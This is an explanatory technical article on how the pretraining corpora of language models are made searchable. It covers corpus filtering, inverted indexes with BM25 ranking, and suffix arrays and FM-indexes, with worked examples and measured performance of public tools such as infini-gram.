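# Full-text search over the pretraining corpora of language models

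## What it means to make a training corpus searchable

A large language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. After each wrong guess, training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The pretraining corpus is the collection used in the first and longest stage of training, before any tuning for use as an assistant. Full-text search over this corpus lets a user enter a word or phrase and find the places where it occurs, much like search in a mail program.

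People usually make a training corpus searchable to check a suspicion, such as that a model scored well on an exam because the exam was in its training text, or that it picked up something dangerous from a web page. Checking requires access to the text. Only the developer can read a closed corpus, and most of the strongest models are trained on closed corpora. The public search tools all cover open corpora, which anyone can download.

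Developers measure corpora in tokens, the words or parts of words into which software splits text before a model processes it. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, equates 4,096 tokens with about 3,000 words. A run of *n* consecutive tokens is an n-gram, so "death of Queen Elizabeth" is a 4-gram if each word is one token. The Apertus models learned from about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Assuming the same ratio of words to tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 80,000 years to read them.

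### From web pages to a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The non-profit foundation behind it regularly scrapes large, semi-random subsets of the web and posts them for download, according to *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022). The archive is therefore a sample of the web. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks of crawling that month collected 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content. The crawler stops reading a file at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so the end of a very long document may be missing.

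Raw web pages make poor training text, so corpus builders discard most of them. FineWeb, a large English corpus, is typical. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's pipeline extracts the readable text from the page code, drops sites on a blocklist of adult addresses, keeps documents that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English, and uses rules to remove repetitive or low-quality text. It then removes near-copies within each crawl and filters once more. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that 96 Common Crawl snapshots yielded 15 trillion tokens after this processing. About 40% of the documents met the English threshold, and the other 60% became the raw material for *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus.

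The effect of filtering is easiest to see in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which comes from a single snapshot of April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.4 trillion tokens of English in that snapshot and 156 billion in the finished corpus, or about one token in nine. The crude filtering rules delete lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, documents of fewer than five sentences, and any document that contains even one word from a list of obscenities. This last rule alone removed 30 million documents. A phrase can therefore be common on the web but absent from C4, and a search of C4 can't distinguish such a phrase from one that nobody ever wrote.

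C4 is small by current standards. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) gives 3 to 15 trillion tokens as the normal range for recent open corpora, and about a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) for all the text Common Crawl has accumulated. For comparison, the Brown Corpus of 1967 had one million tokens, according to *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026).

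These token counts depend on how the software splits the text, so two corpora whose counts differ by a quarter may well be the same size. For C4, Dodge and colleagues report 156 billion tokens, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) reports 153.6 billion with a different tokenizer, and *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives 200 billion.

### Reading once instead of every time

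The simplest way to search a text is to read it from start to end and note every match, which takes time proportional to the text's length. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with DCLM-baseline, a 16.7-terabyte corpus, and ran their speed tests on disks that deliver 1,200 megabytes a second. At that rate, a single pass over the corpus takes almost four hours, and a pass over a petabyte takes nearly ten days. Splitting the work across a hundred machines would shorten the wait, but each search would occupy all of them. Investigators rarely need just one search, and the wording of the next usually depends on what the last one found.

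An index is a data structure built once from the corpus so that later queries don't have to read the whole corpus again. Lookups are fast because the entries are sorted. A search can start in the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the entry, and repeat, which takes about 40 steps to find one entry among 1.4 trillion. Liu and colleagues built an index of this general kind for a corpus of that size in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, after which counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Xu and colleagues built a more compact but slower index. It could count a string of up to ten bytes within 0.4 seconds in every corpus they had indexed, but a string of 1,000 bytes took 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline.

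Making a corpus searchable mainly requires disk space. The index of Xu and colleagues takes up 0.44 times the size of the text, and others take up several times the size of the text. The computation is small compared with training. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed a large part of the Apertus training data in 7,741 machine-hours, including trial runs, which they put at less than 0.1% of the computation used to train the models. For a developer who can afford to train a model, then, the computation required is a weak excuse for not having an index.

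A less visible drawback is that whoever builds the index decides in advance which searches users can run. If the index stores every word in lower case, users cannot search for "Polish" without also getting "polish".

Elazar and colleagues pair their search index with a counting component that still goes through the whole corpus. It handles questions that don't begin with a phrase to look up, such as how long the documents are, how many are duplicates, and which n-grams are most common.

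### Counting and retrieving

Search engines for corpora perform two basic operations. They count how many times a string occurs, and they retrieve the documents that contain it, or at least the passage around each match.

A count alone can be informative. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occur 42 times in a trillion-token corpus, and the next word is always "Approach", the end of a textbook's title. Counting also takes little compute, and in their search engine, infini-gram, the time doesn't depend on how common the phrase is. But some tools count occurrences while others count documents, and the two numbers can differ greatly. Elazar and colleagues found a run of ten question marks about 9 million times in C4. A single line of a hundred question marks contains 91 such runs, if overlapping ones count, so the number of documents may be much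 lower.

Retrieval takes longer, both for the machine and especially for the person reading the results. It can also raise problems of access, since a tool that returns whole documents gives users the corpus itself. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, therefore showed only snippets of up to 128 words from ROOTS, the multilingual corpus used to train the language model BLOOM. Their example shows why the results still have to be read. ROOTS contains 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but the passages are about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. Someone who saw only the count might conclude that BLOOM could have learned of the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

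### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how good a search is. Let $R$ be the set of documents in the corpus that are relevant to the question, and $F$ the set of documents that the search found. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap F|}{|R|}.$$

Precision is the share of the found documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found. The 231 references have a precision of zero for the question about Elizabeth II, but it would be close to one for a question about Elizabeth I. The precision differs because relevance depends on the question, while the engine only matches strings.

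A user can calculate only one of the two measures, precision. Suppose an auditor wants every document about heart attacks in a corpus of 1,000. She searches for "heart attack" and reads the 20 documents the search returns. Of these, 15 are about the illness, and the other 5 use the phrase figuratively, as in "I nearly had a heart attack when I saw the bill". She can calculate that precision is 15/20, or 75%, because she has read every document returned.

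To calculate recall, she needs $|R|$, the number of documents about heart attacks in the whole corpus. The search results don't show how many of the 980 documents left out are about heart attacks. Some may say only "myocardial infarction", be in French, or describe a man clutching his chest without naming the condition. If the search missed 5 relevant documents, recall is 15/20, again 75%. If it missed 285, recall is 15/300, or 5%.

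In a corpus of 1,000 documents, someone could check what a search missed by reading all the rest. C4 has 365 million, so she would have to read a random sample instead, which works for common subjects but not for rare ones. Suppose she reads 10,000 random documents from those the search left out and finds nothing relevant. When a sample of $n$ contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about $3/n$, so the corpus could still hold around 110,000 relevant documents that the search missed. That gives her little reassurance on a topic where a handful of documents might matter.

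She can also try another query. If "myocardial infarction" finds 40 new documents about the illness, the recall of her first search was at most 15/55, or 27%. Further queries can lower that upper bound, but a query that finds nothing new doesn't show that the remaining documents are irrelevant, because she may have guessed their wording wrong again.

### The public tools

Public search over training text at this scale is only about five years old. The years below are when each tool appeared; *What's In My Big Data?* circulated in 2023, before its conference publication.

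| Year | Tool | Built by | Text covered | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | C4 index | Dodge and colleagues | 156 billion tokens | word search over a web-scale corpus |
| 2023 | ROOTS search tool | Piktus and colleagues | 1.6 TB, 46 natural languages plus code | exact and looser "fuzzy" search together |
| 2023 | What's In My Big Data | Elazar and colleagues | ten corpora, over 35 TB | the same analyses on every corpus |
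| 2024 | infini-gram | Liu and colleagues | 5 trillion tokens | counts for phrases of any length in milliseconds |
| 2025 | infini-gram mini | Xu and colleagues | 46 TB, later 83 TB | an index smaller than the text |
| 2025 | Apertus index | Altemir Mariñas and colleagues | 8.6 trillion tokens | word search over more than half of one model family's training data |
| 2026 | SoftMatcha 2 | Yoneda and colleagues | 1.4 trillion tokens | phrase search that also accepts similar words |

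The C4 index, the Apertus index and What's In My Big Data look up words in a table. Infini-gram, infini-gram mini and SoftMatcha 2 look up strings in sorted text. The ROOTS tool has one engine of each kind.

### What a hit proves, and what its absence proves

Anyone who relies on these tools has to work out what a hit proves and what the absence of one proves.

A hit proves that a string is in the indexed text, but not that the model was trained on it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed whole datasets from which the Apertus training run drew samples, so a document in their index may never have reached the model. Training on a passage also doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce it. Piktus and colleagues gave BLOOM the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", which appears at least 47 times in its training corpus, ROOTS, and the model continued it correctly. It failed on a less famous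 line from *Macbeth* that appears in ROOTS at least 7 times.

If an index covers the whole corpus and the matching is literal, a search with no hits proves that the exact string is not in the corpus. The first condition often fails. The Apertus index, for example, covers only 8.6 of 15.2 trillion tokens. Even when a string is absent from the corpus, a model may still write it. The wrong ending that BLOOM supplied for the *Macbeth* line occurs nowhere in ROOTS word for word, but dozens of passages use "good" and "harm" close together, and Piktus and colleagues think those passages were its likely source.

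Finding no hits is even weaker evidence of absence if the question is about content rather than wording, since a document that makes the same point in other words produces no hit. Yoneda and colleagues found test questions in training corpora that existing methods had missed, using a search that also accepted similar words and small insertions or deletions.

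## Word-based search with inverted indexes

An inverted index lists every word of a corpus together with the documents and positions where it occurs, like the index at the back of a book. The C4, Apertus and What's In My Big Data indexes use this design, as does half of the ROOTS tool.

### A small index built by hand

Take a corpus of three documents:

1. the old bridge crosses the river
2. the river bridge is old
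3. an old stone bridge

An indexer goes through the documents word by word, records where each word occurs, and sorts the words alphabetically. The numbers in the table are positions, so "river" is the sixth word of document 1 and the second word of document 2.

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | | | 1 |
| bridge | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| crosses | 4 | | |
| is | | 4 | |
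| old | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| river | 6 | 2 | |
| stone | | | 3 |
| the | 1, 5 | 1 | |

A real index stores each row as a list without the empty cells. From here on, a search reads only the table, not the documents.

A single-word query reads one row. "River" returns documents 1 and 2.

A Boolean query combines rows with AND, OR and NOT. For "bridge AND river", the engine keeps the documents that both rows share, again 1 and 2. "Bridge AND NOT river" leaves document 3. Because every row lists its documents in ascending order, the engine can combine two rows by reading through them together, once each.

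A phrase query also uses the positions. All three documents contain "old" and "bridge", but "bridge" comes directly after "old" only in document 1.

Slop is the number of extra words that a phrase query allows between its terms. With a slop of 1, "old bridge" also finds the "old stone bridge" of document 3. It still misses document 2, which is also about an old bridge, because the two words appear in the opposite order there. To find document 2 as well, a searcher has to use "old AND bridge", which also matches a long document that mentions an old man on page 1 and a bridge on page 40.

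### What the analyzer does to the text

Before indexing, the engine passes each document through an analyzer, a set of rules for splitting and normalizing text. It applies the same rules to the query so that the two can match. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes one analyzer in detail. The researchers indexed about 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, Swiss German and French text from FineWeb-2 with Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. The table shows how their analyzer's six steps change an invented line of web code, `<p>The résumés of <b>AIDS</b> nurses</p>`.

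| Step | Result | What becomes findable | What blurs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML stripping | The résumés of AIDS nurses | phrases with a tag in the middle | tutorials lose the tags they explain |
| Splitting into words | The / résumés / of / AIDS / nurses | words next to punctuation | "C", "C++" and "C#" |
| Lowercasing | the / résumés / of / aids / nurses | words in headings or at the start of a sentence | the illness AIDS and the word "aids" |
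| Accent folding | the / resumes / of / aids / nurses | "résumés", even if the searcher types no accents | "résumé" and the verb "resume" |
| Stop-word removal | resumes / aids / nurses | little, but "the" no longer floods the results | phrases made up of common words |
| Stemming | resum / aid / nurs | "nurse" and "nursing" | "university" and "universe" |

After the last step, a search for "AIDS" also returns hearing aids and aid agencies.

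Stop words are very common words that an index can leave out to save space. The usual English lists include every word of "To be or not to be", the phrase Piktus and colleagues tried on BLOOM, so an engine that uses such a list has no words left to look up. A removed word still seems to leave a gap in the text. Altemir Marinas and colleagues remove "and", but in their example "climate change" matches "climate and change" only with a slop of 1, which allows a gap of one word. They also use an English stop list and stemmer, although none of their four languages is English.

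To recover some of the lost distinctions, they stored each text in three searchable versions, one of which skips accent folding, stop-word removal and stemming. But the query type that searches this version accepts only single words. Phrase queries run on the fully analyzed text, so "climate change" also finds "climates changed". The Apertus index probably behaves the same way. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues list only the first four steps for it, but their example of a phrase match has the stem "climat" directly before the stem "chang".

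### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching finds words in spite of typing errors. It relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of word $a$ and the first $j$ letters of word $b$. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and

$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\},$$

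where the bracket is 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they are the same. The three options are to delete a letter, insert one, or pair up the last two letters.

Tolerance for spelling errors lets a search for "changge" match "change", which is one edit away. It also brings in unrelated words, because "climat" is one edit from both "climate" and "climax". It doesn't bring in synonyms such as "illness" and "disease", which are six edits apart.

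The engine compares the query word with the index's list of words, usually allowing one or two edits, and then merges the rows of all the words that qualify. For web text that list is very long, because it contains every misspelling, product code and foreign name. Elazar and colleagues estimate that C4 has 759 million unique words. Fuzzy queries are therefore slow. On the German part of FineWeb-2, a 400-gigabyte index, they took 3.5 seconds on average, against 0.09 seconds for phrase queries. (The abstract of the same report promises that every search takes under 2 seconds.)

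Altemir Marinas and colleagues ran the same roughly 50 terms from Weaponized Words, a dictionary of slurs and insults, through several query types. On the small Swiss German index, a term averaged 15 hits as an exact word, 21 as a phrase, 210 when a match on any one of its words was enough, and 520 with fuzzy matching. The exact-word average is a little too low because those queries return nothing for terms of several words, but a count of offensive terms is still hard to interpret without knowing the query type.

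The averages on the larger indexes are much closer together, mostly between 5,000 and 9,400. Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 hits by default, and that limit may well have reduced the differences.

### Ranking with BM25

A query with thousands of hits needs an order in which to read them. Elasticsearch sorts by a score called BM25, short for "Best Matching 25". For a document $D$ and a query $Q$, it is

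$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_q+0.5}{n_q+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_q\,(k_1+1)}{f_q+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}.$$

The sum runs over the words $q$ of the query. $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus, and $n_q$ is the number that contain $q$. $f_q$ is how often $q$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ is the length of $D$ in words, and $L$ is the average document length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are usually 1.2 and 0.75.

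The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows each time a word is repeated, but by less each time. In a document of average length, ten occurrences count about twice as much as one, and no number of occurrences counts more than 2.2 times as much. The term with $|D|/L$ lowers the score of long documents, which contain more of every word simply because they are long.

In the three-document corpus, a search for "stone" or "river" ranks document 3 first with a score of 1.07, because it is the only document that contains "stone". Documents 1 and 2 both contain "river" once, but document 2 scores higher (0.47 versus 0.43) because it is shorter.

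BM25 measures how prominent the query words are in a document, so a page that denies a claim can score as high as one that makes it. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of an English corpus for documents containing any of the words in "vaccines cause autism", the top result was a parenting page explaining that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism.

### From C4 to FineWeb-2

Linguists were using Elasticsearch on web text before anyone audited training corpora with it. *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from CommonCrawl* (2017) describes an index of 14.3 billion sentences with their grammatical structure. The compressed corpus took up 2.6 terabytes, and the index took up at least 15, which was too much to distribute.

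Dodge and colleagues put their C4 index online in 2021 and planned to host it only until the end of that year. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues identify it as an Elasticsearch index. Piktus and colleagues criticized the lack of documentation on which variant of C4 it covered. This is a serious gap because Dodge and colleagues hosted three variants, two of them without the obscenity filter.

For *What's In My Big Data*, Elazar and colleagues wrote a layer on top of Elasticsearch that lets scripts run searches in bulk. They used it to search four corpora for the test questions of 82 datasets. Every question had at least two parts, such as a passage and a claim about it, and counted as present only if a single document contained all of them (a Boolean AND).

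Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that Elasticsearch wasn't designed for corpora of this size, that indexing takes a few days, and that the servers are expensive to keep running. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *WIMBD* site, researchers can request individual access keys for C4, OpenWebText, RedPajama and Dolma, but not for the Pile or LAION, for legal reasons.

The ROOTS tool offers both fuzzy and exact search. Its "fuzzy" search is ordinary word search with BM25 ranking, which tolerates missing words and a different word order, but does not use edit distance. Piktus and colleagues built 13 separate word indexes for it, most of them for a single language, using Lucene, the software library inside Elasticsearch. If the user puts the query in quotation marks, the tool switches to exact search on a string index, where even capitals and punctuation must match.

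The word search covers 2.2 billion snippets of at most 128 words, cut from 598 million documents. The engine scores each snippet separately, so two query words that are 200 words apart in the same document never count toward the same score.

The largest of these collections is the Elasticsearch database described in *Unearthing Large Scale Domain-Specific Knowledge from Public Corpora* (2024), which is not an audit tool. The paper reports that the database is 50 terabytes, draws on Common Crawl data from 2016 to 2023, and answers a query within 100 milliseconds.

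### The Apertus build

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed every dataset from the first phase of Apertus training. That phase used only about 5 trillion tokens, but the index covers 8.6 of 15.2 trillion tokens because it includes all of each dataset, even those that the phase only sampled. English web pages account for 4.8 trillion of the indexed tokens and pages in other languages for 3.6 trillion. The rest is mostly code.

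The work ran on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that couldn't use the standard Elasticsearch package because of its Arm processors and security rules. The team built its own package, but a system setting they couldn't change forced them to turn off memory mapping, which lets a program read files on disk as if they were in memory. Turning it off slowed disk access and increased memory use, so an ordinary server might perform better than the team reported.

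The project took 7,741 machine-hours, under 0.1% of the training computation, and used about 4.3 megawatt-hours of electricity. The machine-hours include searches, trial runs and tuning, while the times reported for the individual datasets add up to about 755 hours.

The table shows the main datasets. The gigabytes per hour follow from the reported sizes and times.

| Data | Size (GB) | Documents per second | GB per hour (approx.) | Index size / data size |
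|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 12,737 | 10,296 | 89 | 1.3 |
| European languages, high quality, duplicates dropped | 2,660 | 589 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| European languages, medium quality | 21 | 1,933 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Other languages, high quality | 992 | 1,315 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Other languages, medium quality | 77 | 5,868 | 96 | 2.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 47 | 11,062 | 118 | 1.7 |
| Program code | 229 | 10,919 | 55 | 1.4 |

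Storage limits indexing speed. Each new document requires two consecutive disk accesses of about 50 microseconds each, which allows roughly 10,000 documents a second. English, mathematics and code were all indexed at about this rate. A storage bottleneck would also explain why extra threads helped so little in the FineWeb-2 project, where going from 2 threads to 16 cut the time to index an English crawl by 4% and increased memory use fivefold.

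Altemir Mariñas and colleagues suspect that the European set was slow because of its varied characters, accents and language-specific rules. But the figure of 589 exaggerates the gap, because it comes from a run that skipped duplicates. About 68% of the documents were duplicates, since that dataset's makers had deliberately repeated good pages. The program still had to read every copy, but the rate apparently counts only the documents it inserted. In gigabytes per hour, the run was as fast as the one on the medium-quality European set.

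Both European sets were still far slower than English, and language alone doesn't explain it. Medium-quality pages in other languages were indexed as fast as English ones. In the FineWeb-2 project, German ran at 79 gigabytes an hour before a final merging step, while the English crawl ran at 42. French ran at less than half the German speed, which Altemir Marinas and colleagues attribute to their own settings. Elasticsearch divides an index into pieces called shards, and they had given French 7 and German 16.

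The index is larger than the data because it holds the text as well as the word lists and positions. The skipped duplicates also explain the low ratio of 1.1, since two thirds of the documents in that set were never indexed. That index takes up about 3.4 kilobytes per inserted document, compared with 2.1 in the medium-quality set.

For the other sets, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that English is uniform and compresses well, while multilingual data requires a larger vocabulary. The ROOTS figures suggest that the extra size comes from mixing languages in one index. When French, Spanish and English each had their own index, the French and Spanish indexes were 1.5 times the size of their text and the English index was 1.6 times. Mixing is unlikely to explain why the ROOTS index for the Indic languages is ten times the size of its data, because the index for the Niger-Congo languages,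 also a mixed group, is only 1.9 times.

### Compared with string indexes

The clearest advantage of word-based search is its support for logical operators. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues object that infini-gram matches only exact text, which makes Boolean and fuzzy queries harder to build. A string index stores all occurrences of a phrase in one block, sorted by the text that follows rather than by document. Finding the documents that two blocks share therefore takes extra work, whereas an inverted index already keeps each word's entries in document order.

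An inverted index has a list of words that can be compared with a misspelled search term. Misspellings are harder to handle with a string index, because a wrong first letter sends the search to a different part of its sorted list.

The disadvantages are size and, for long phrases, speed. The Apertus index is larger than its text, while the compact string index of Xu and colleagues is less than half the size of its text. A phrase query also needs the row for every word in the phrase, and the rows for common words are very large. On the Swiss German index, which is under 400 megabytes, Altemir Marinas and colleagues measured an average of 15 milliseconds for ten words and 101 milliseconds for 300. Infini-gram averages under 20 milliseconds on a corpus thousands of times larger, but the compact string index is also slow on long strings.

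The search was also slightly inexact in the Swiss German test. All the search strings came from the indexed text, so each should have produced a hit, but 1.3% of the single words produced none, perhaps because they were on the English stop list.

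## Exact string search with suffix arrays and FM-indexes

A word index can only find what its analyzer kept. Infini-gram and infini-gram mini avoid this limit by treating the corpus as one long string and sorting every position in it by the text that follows. Users can then get exact counts for phrases made of punctuation or very common words, such as "To be or not to be".

### A suffix array by hand

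A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The text `banana$` has seven suffixes, one for each position from 0 to 6. The dollar sign marks the end of the text and sorts before every letter. In alphabetical order, the suffixes are:

| Row | Position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | `$` |
| 1 | 5 | `a$` |
| 2 | 3 | `ana$` |
| 3 | 1 | `anana$` |
| 4 | 0 | `banana$` |
| 5 | 4 | `na$` |
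| 6 | 2 | `nana$` |

The suffix array is the column of positions: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. The index doesn't store the suffixes, because the engine can read each one from the text at its position.

Each occurrence of "ana" begins a suffix, and sorting places suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The occurrences therefore form one continuous block of rows, and the engine can count them by finding only the two ends of the block, which takes two binary searches.

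To find where the block starts, the engine first checks the middle row, row 3. Its suffix `anana$` begins with "ana", so the block starts at row 3 or earlier. Row 1, `a$`, sorts before "ana", so the block starts after row 1. Row 2, `ana$`, begins with "ana", so the block starts at row 2.

The engine then looks for the first row after the block, again starting with row 3, which still belongs to the block. It next checks row 5, `na$`, and row 4, `banana$`, which both lie past the block. The count is therefore 4 − 2 = 2. Rows 2 and 3 hold the positions of the two occurrences, 3 and 1, which overlap in the middle "a" of "banana".

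With $N$ rows, the end of the block could be in any of $N+1$ places, so repeated halving finds it in at most $\lceil \log_2(N+1) \rceil$ comparisons, or 3 for `banana$`. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the logarithm is 40.3, so the engine needs at most 41 comparisons for each end, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

If the string doesn't occur, both searches stop at the same point. "Anab", for example, would belong between rows 2 and 3. One of these two neighbors must start with the longest beginning of the query that occurs in the text, here "ana", so a failed search still shows how much of the query matches. Liu uses this shortcut in OLMoTrace, which highlights the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data.

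### How infini-gram works

Liu and colleagues apply the method to tokens instead of letters. Their software replaces each token of the corpus with a two-byte number and writes these numbers in order to a file called the token array. Two bytes can represent 65,536 values, enough for the vocabulary of Llama 2, whose tokenizer they use most. One reserved value separates the documents.

The suffix array stores a 5-byte pointer for each token. Together, the suffix array and the tokenized corpus take 7 bytes per token, or 9.8 terabytes for the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open corpus. This is close to the 10 terabytes that Liu and colleagues report.

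The pointer size also limits how much text one suffix array can cover. A five-byte (40-bit) pointer can address $2^{40}$ bytes of the token array, or $2^{39}$ tokens (about 550 billion). Infini-gram's guide, *Indexing Custom Datasets*, gives the same limit. The software splits larger corpora into shards, each with its own suffix array, and adds up the shards' counts.

Sharding also reduces the memory needed to build the index. Building a suffix array requires random access to the text, so a shard's whole token array has to fit in memory. RedPajama's token array is 2.8 terabytes, more than twice the memory of the machine that indexed it in 48 hours, which had about 1.1 terabytes.

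Users can combine indexes of separate corpora by adding their counts, provided the indexes share a tokenizer. They can also exclude part of a corpus by subtracting its counts from those for the whole. Neither operation requires building a new index.

At search time, the index stays on disk. Nearly all the time goes into disk reads, since each comparison jumps to an unpredictable place in the files. The length of the query hardly matters, because a single read brings in 4,096 bytes, enough for about 2,000 tokens. On the Pile, an older open corpus with 360 billion tokens in this index, a count took 7 milliseconds for a single token and 13 or 14 for anything from 2 to 1,000 tokens. The engine searches for both ends of the block at once and handles all shards in parallel. It also requests data from the disk before it needs them, which alone made searches about five times faster. (SoftMatcha 2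 uses a suffix array that its developers designed around disk access.)

The search also gives the positions of all matches. To find the document containing a match, the engine runs another binary search in a list of the documents' starting points. This avoids reading outward from the match to a separator, which could be slow because some documents are 20 million tokens long.

Infini-gram also accepts AND and OR, but with restrictions that can mislead users. According to *API Endpoint*, its documentation for automated queries, a search for two terms joined by AND counts only places where they are at most 100 tokens apart, a limit users can raise to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random sample of them. The count for two common terms can then be zero even though they occur together, as in the documentation's example, "birds AND oil". Each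 result indicates whether the count is approximate, and an auditor who overlooks this could wrongly conclude that the terms never appear near each other in the corpus.

### The language model it was built for

Liu and colleagues built infini-gram to revive the n-gram model, an old kind of language model that predicts the next word from counts. If "natural language" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "processing" follows it 600 times, the model gives "processing" a probability of 60%.

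Such models traditionally looked back at no more than four tokens, because they stored the counts in a table that grows rapidly with the length of the phrases. For RedPajama, a table of all 5-grams would take up 28 terabytes. A suffix array can count a phrase of any length without a table, so Liu and colleagues removed the limit and called the result the ∞-gram model. It finds the longest ending $s$ of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and then computes

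$$P_\infty(w \mid \text{preceding text}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w)}{\text{count}(s)}.$$

To predict what comes after "I love natural language", for example, the model first searches for it. If neither the whole phrase nor "love natural language" occurs, the model uses the counts for "natural language".

With the Pile as its corpus, the model gave the actual next token of human-written text a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it found a match of at least 15 tokens, the rate rose above 75%. Liu and colleagues also averaged its predictions with those of neural language models, which lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by up to 73%.

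The combined model was much worse at generating text. Liu later reported that it often began to recite training documents unrelated to the topic. He suspects that the ∞-gram model is too confident, since it often allows only one next token.

The search engine has been more useful than the language model. By July 2025, the search engine had answered more than 700 million automated queries, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post on Liu's website.

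### How tokens can hide a string

Infini-gram splits each query into tokens and searches for that exact sequence. According to its documentation, a search for "a" therefore counts only the word "a", not the letter inside other words.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "banana" into "ban" and "ana". A search for "ana" then finds one occurrence instead of two. If the tokenizer splits the query "nana" into "na" and "na", the search finds nothing, although "banana" contains "nana".

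A search can also miss whole phrases, because many tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of the token. When a user searches for "University of Washington", infini-gram shows the first token as "University" with a space in front. In "(University of Washington)", the word follows a bracket, so the tokenizer will normally choose a different token and the search will miss this occurrence. A quotation mark or a line break before the phrase can have the same effect. The search should still find "University of Washington's", but only if the tokenizer keeps "Washington" as a single token there.

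Token boundaries can only make a count too low, since any matching sequence of tokens spells out the query. A hit is therefore as reliable as in any other exact search, but a count of zero is weaker evidence that the text is absent. Users can recover some of the missing matches by repeating the query with a bracket or quotation mark in front, or by dropping the first word. Searches probably miss long technical names most often, because tokenizers cut them into many short pieces.

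The obvious remedy is to index the individual bytes of the text, but each byte would then need its own five-byte pointer in a suffix array. The index, including the text, would be six times the size of the text, or 100 terabytes for the 16.7 terabytes of DCLM-baseline. Liu gives this factor of six for the original infini-gram, but it doesn't apply there because infini-gram stores one pointer per token. At 7 bytes for each of DCLM-baseline's 4.34 trillion tokens, infini-gram needs 30 terabytes, or 1.8 times the size of the text.

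### The Burrows-Wheeler transform

Infini-gram mini indexes bytes in much less space by using an FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini introduced in 2000. Genetics researchers have long used FM-indexes to search DNA sequences. An FM-index stores a rearranged copy of the text, the Burrows-Wheeler transform, instead of a full suffix array.

To construct the transform, take the sorted suffixes and write down the symbol that comes directly before each one:

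| Row | Position | Suffix | Symbol before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | `$` | `a` |
| 1 | 5 | `a$` | `n` |
| 2 | 3 | `ana$` | `n` |
| 3 | 1 | `anana$` | `b` |
| 4 | 0 | `banana$` | `$` |
| 5 | 4 | `na$` | `a` |
| 6 | 2 | `nana$` | `a` |

Nothing comes before `banana$`, so its row gets the end mark. Read from top to bottom, the last column is the transform, `annb$aa`.

The transform tends to group identical letters, which makes its output easy to compress. For example, in a large English corpus, thousands of neighboring rows begin with "he cat" or "he city", and nearly all are preceded by a "t".

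The rearrangement loses no information, because a simple formula leads from any suffix to the one that is one symbol longer. Let $L$ be the transform and $L[i]$ its symbol in row $i$. Let $C[c]$ be the number of symbols in the text that sort before $c$, and let $\text{rank}(c,i)$ be the number of times $c$ occurs in $L$ above row $i$. Then

$$\text{LF}(i) = C\big[L[i]\big] + \text{rank}\big(L[i],\, i\big)$$

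is the row of the longer suffix. This is the LF-mapping, short for "last to first". For `banana$`, $C$ is 0 for the end mark, 1 for "a", 4 for "b" and 5 for "n".

For example, row 2 holds `ana$`, which has an "n" before it. One "n" occurs above this one in the transform, so $\text{LF}(2) = 5 + 1 = 6$, and row 6 holds `nana$`.

The formula works because putting the same letter in front of two suffixes doesn't change their order. All suffixes that begin with "n" form a block starting at row 5, sorted by the text after the "n". Rows 1 and 2, which have an "n" before them, are sorted by that same text. So the first "n" in the transform belongs to the first row of the block, and the second "n" to the second row.

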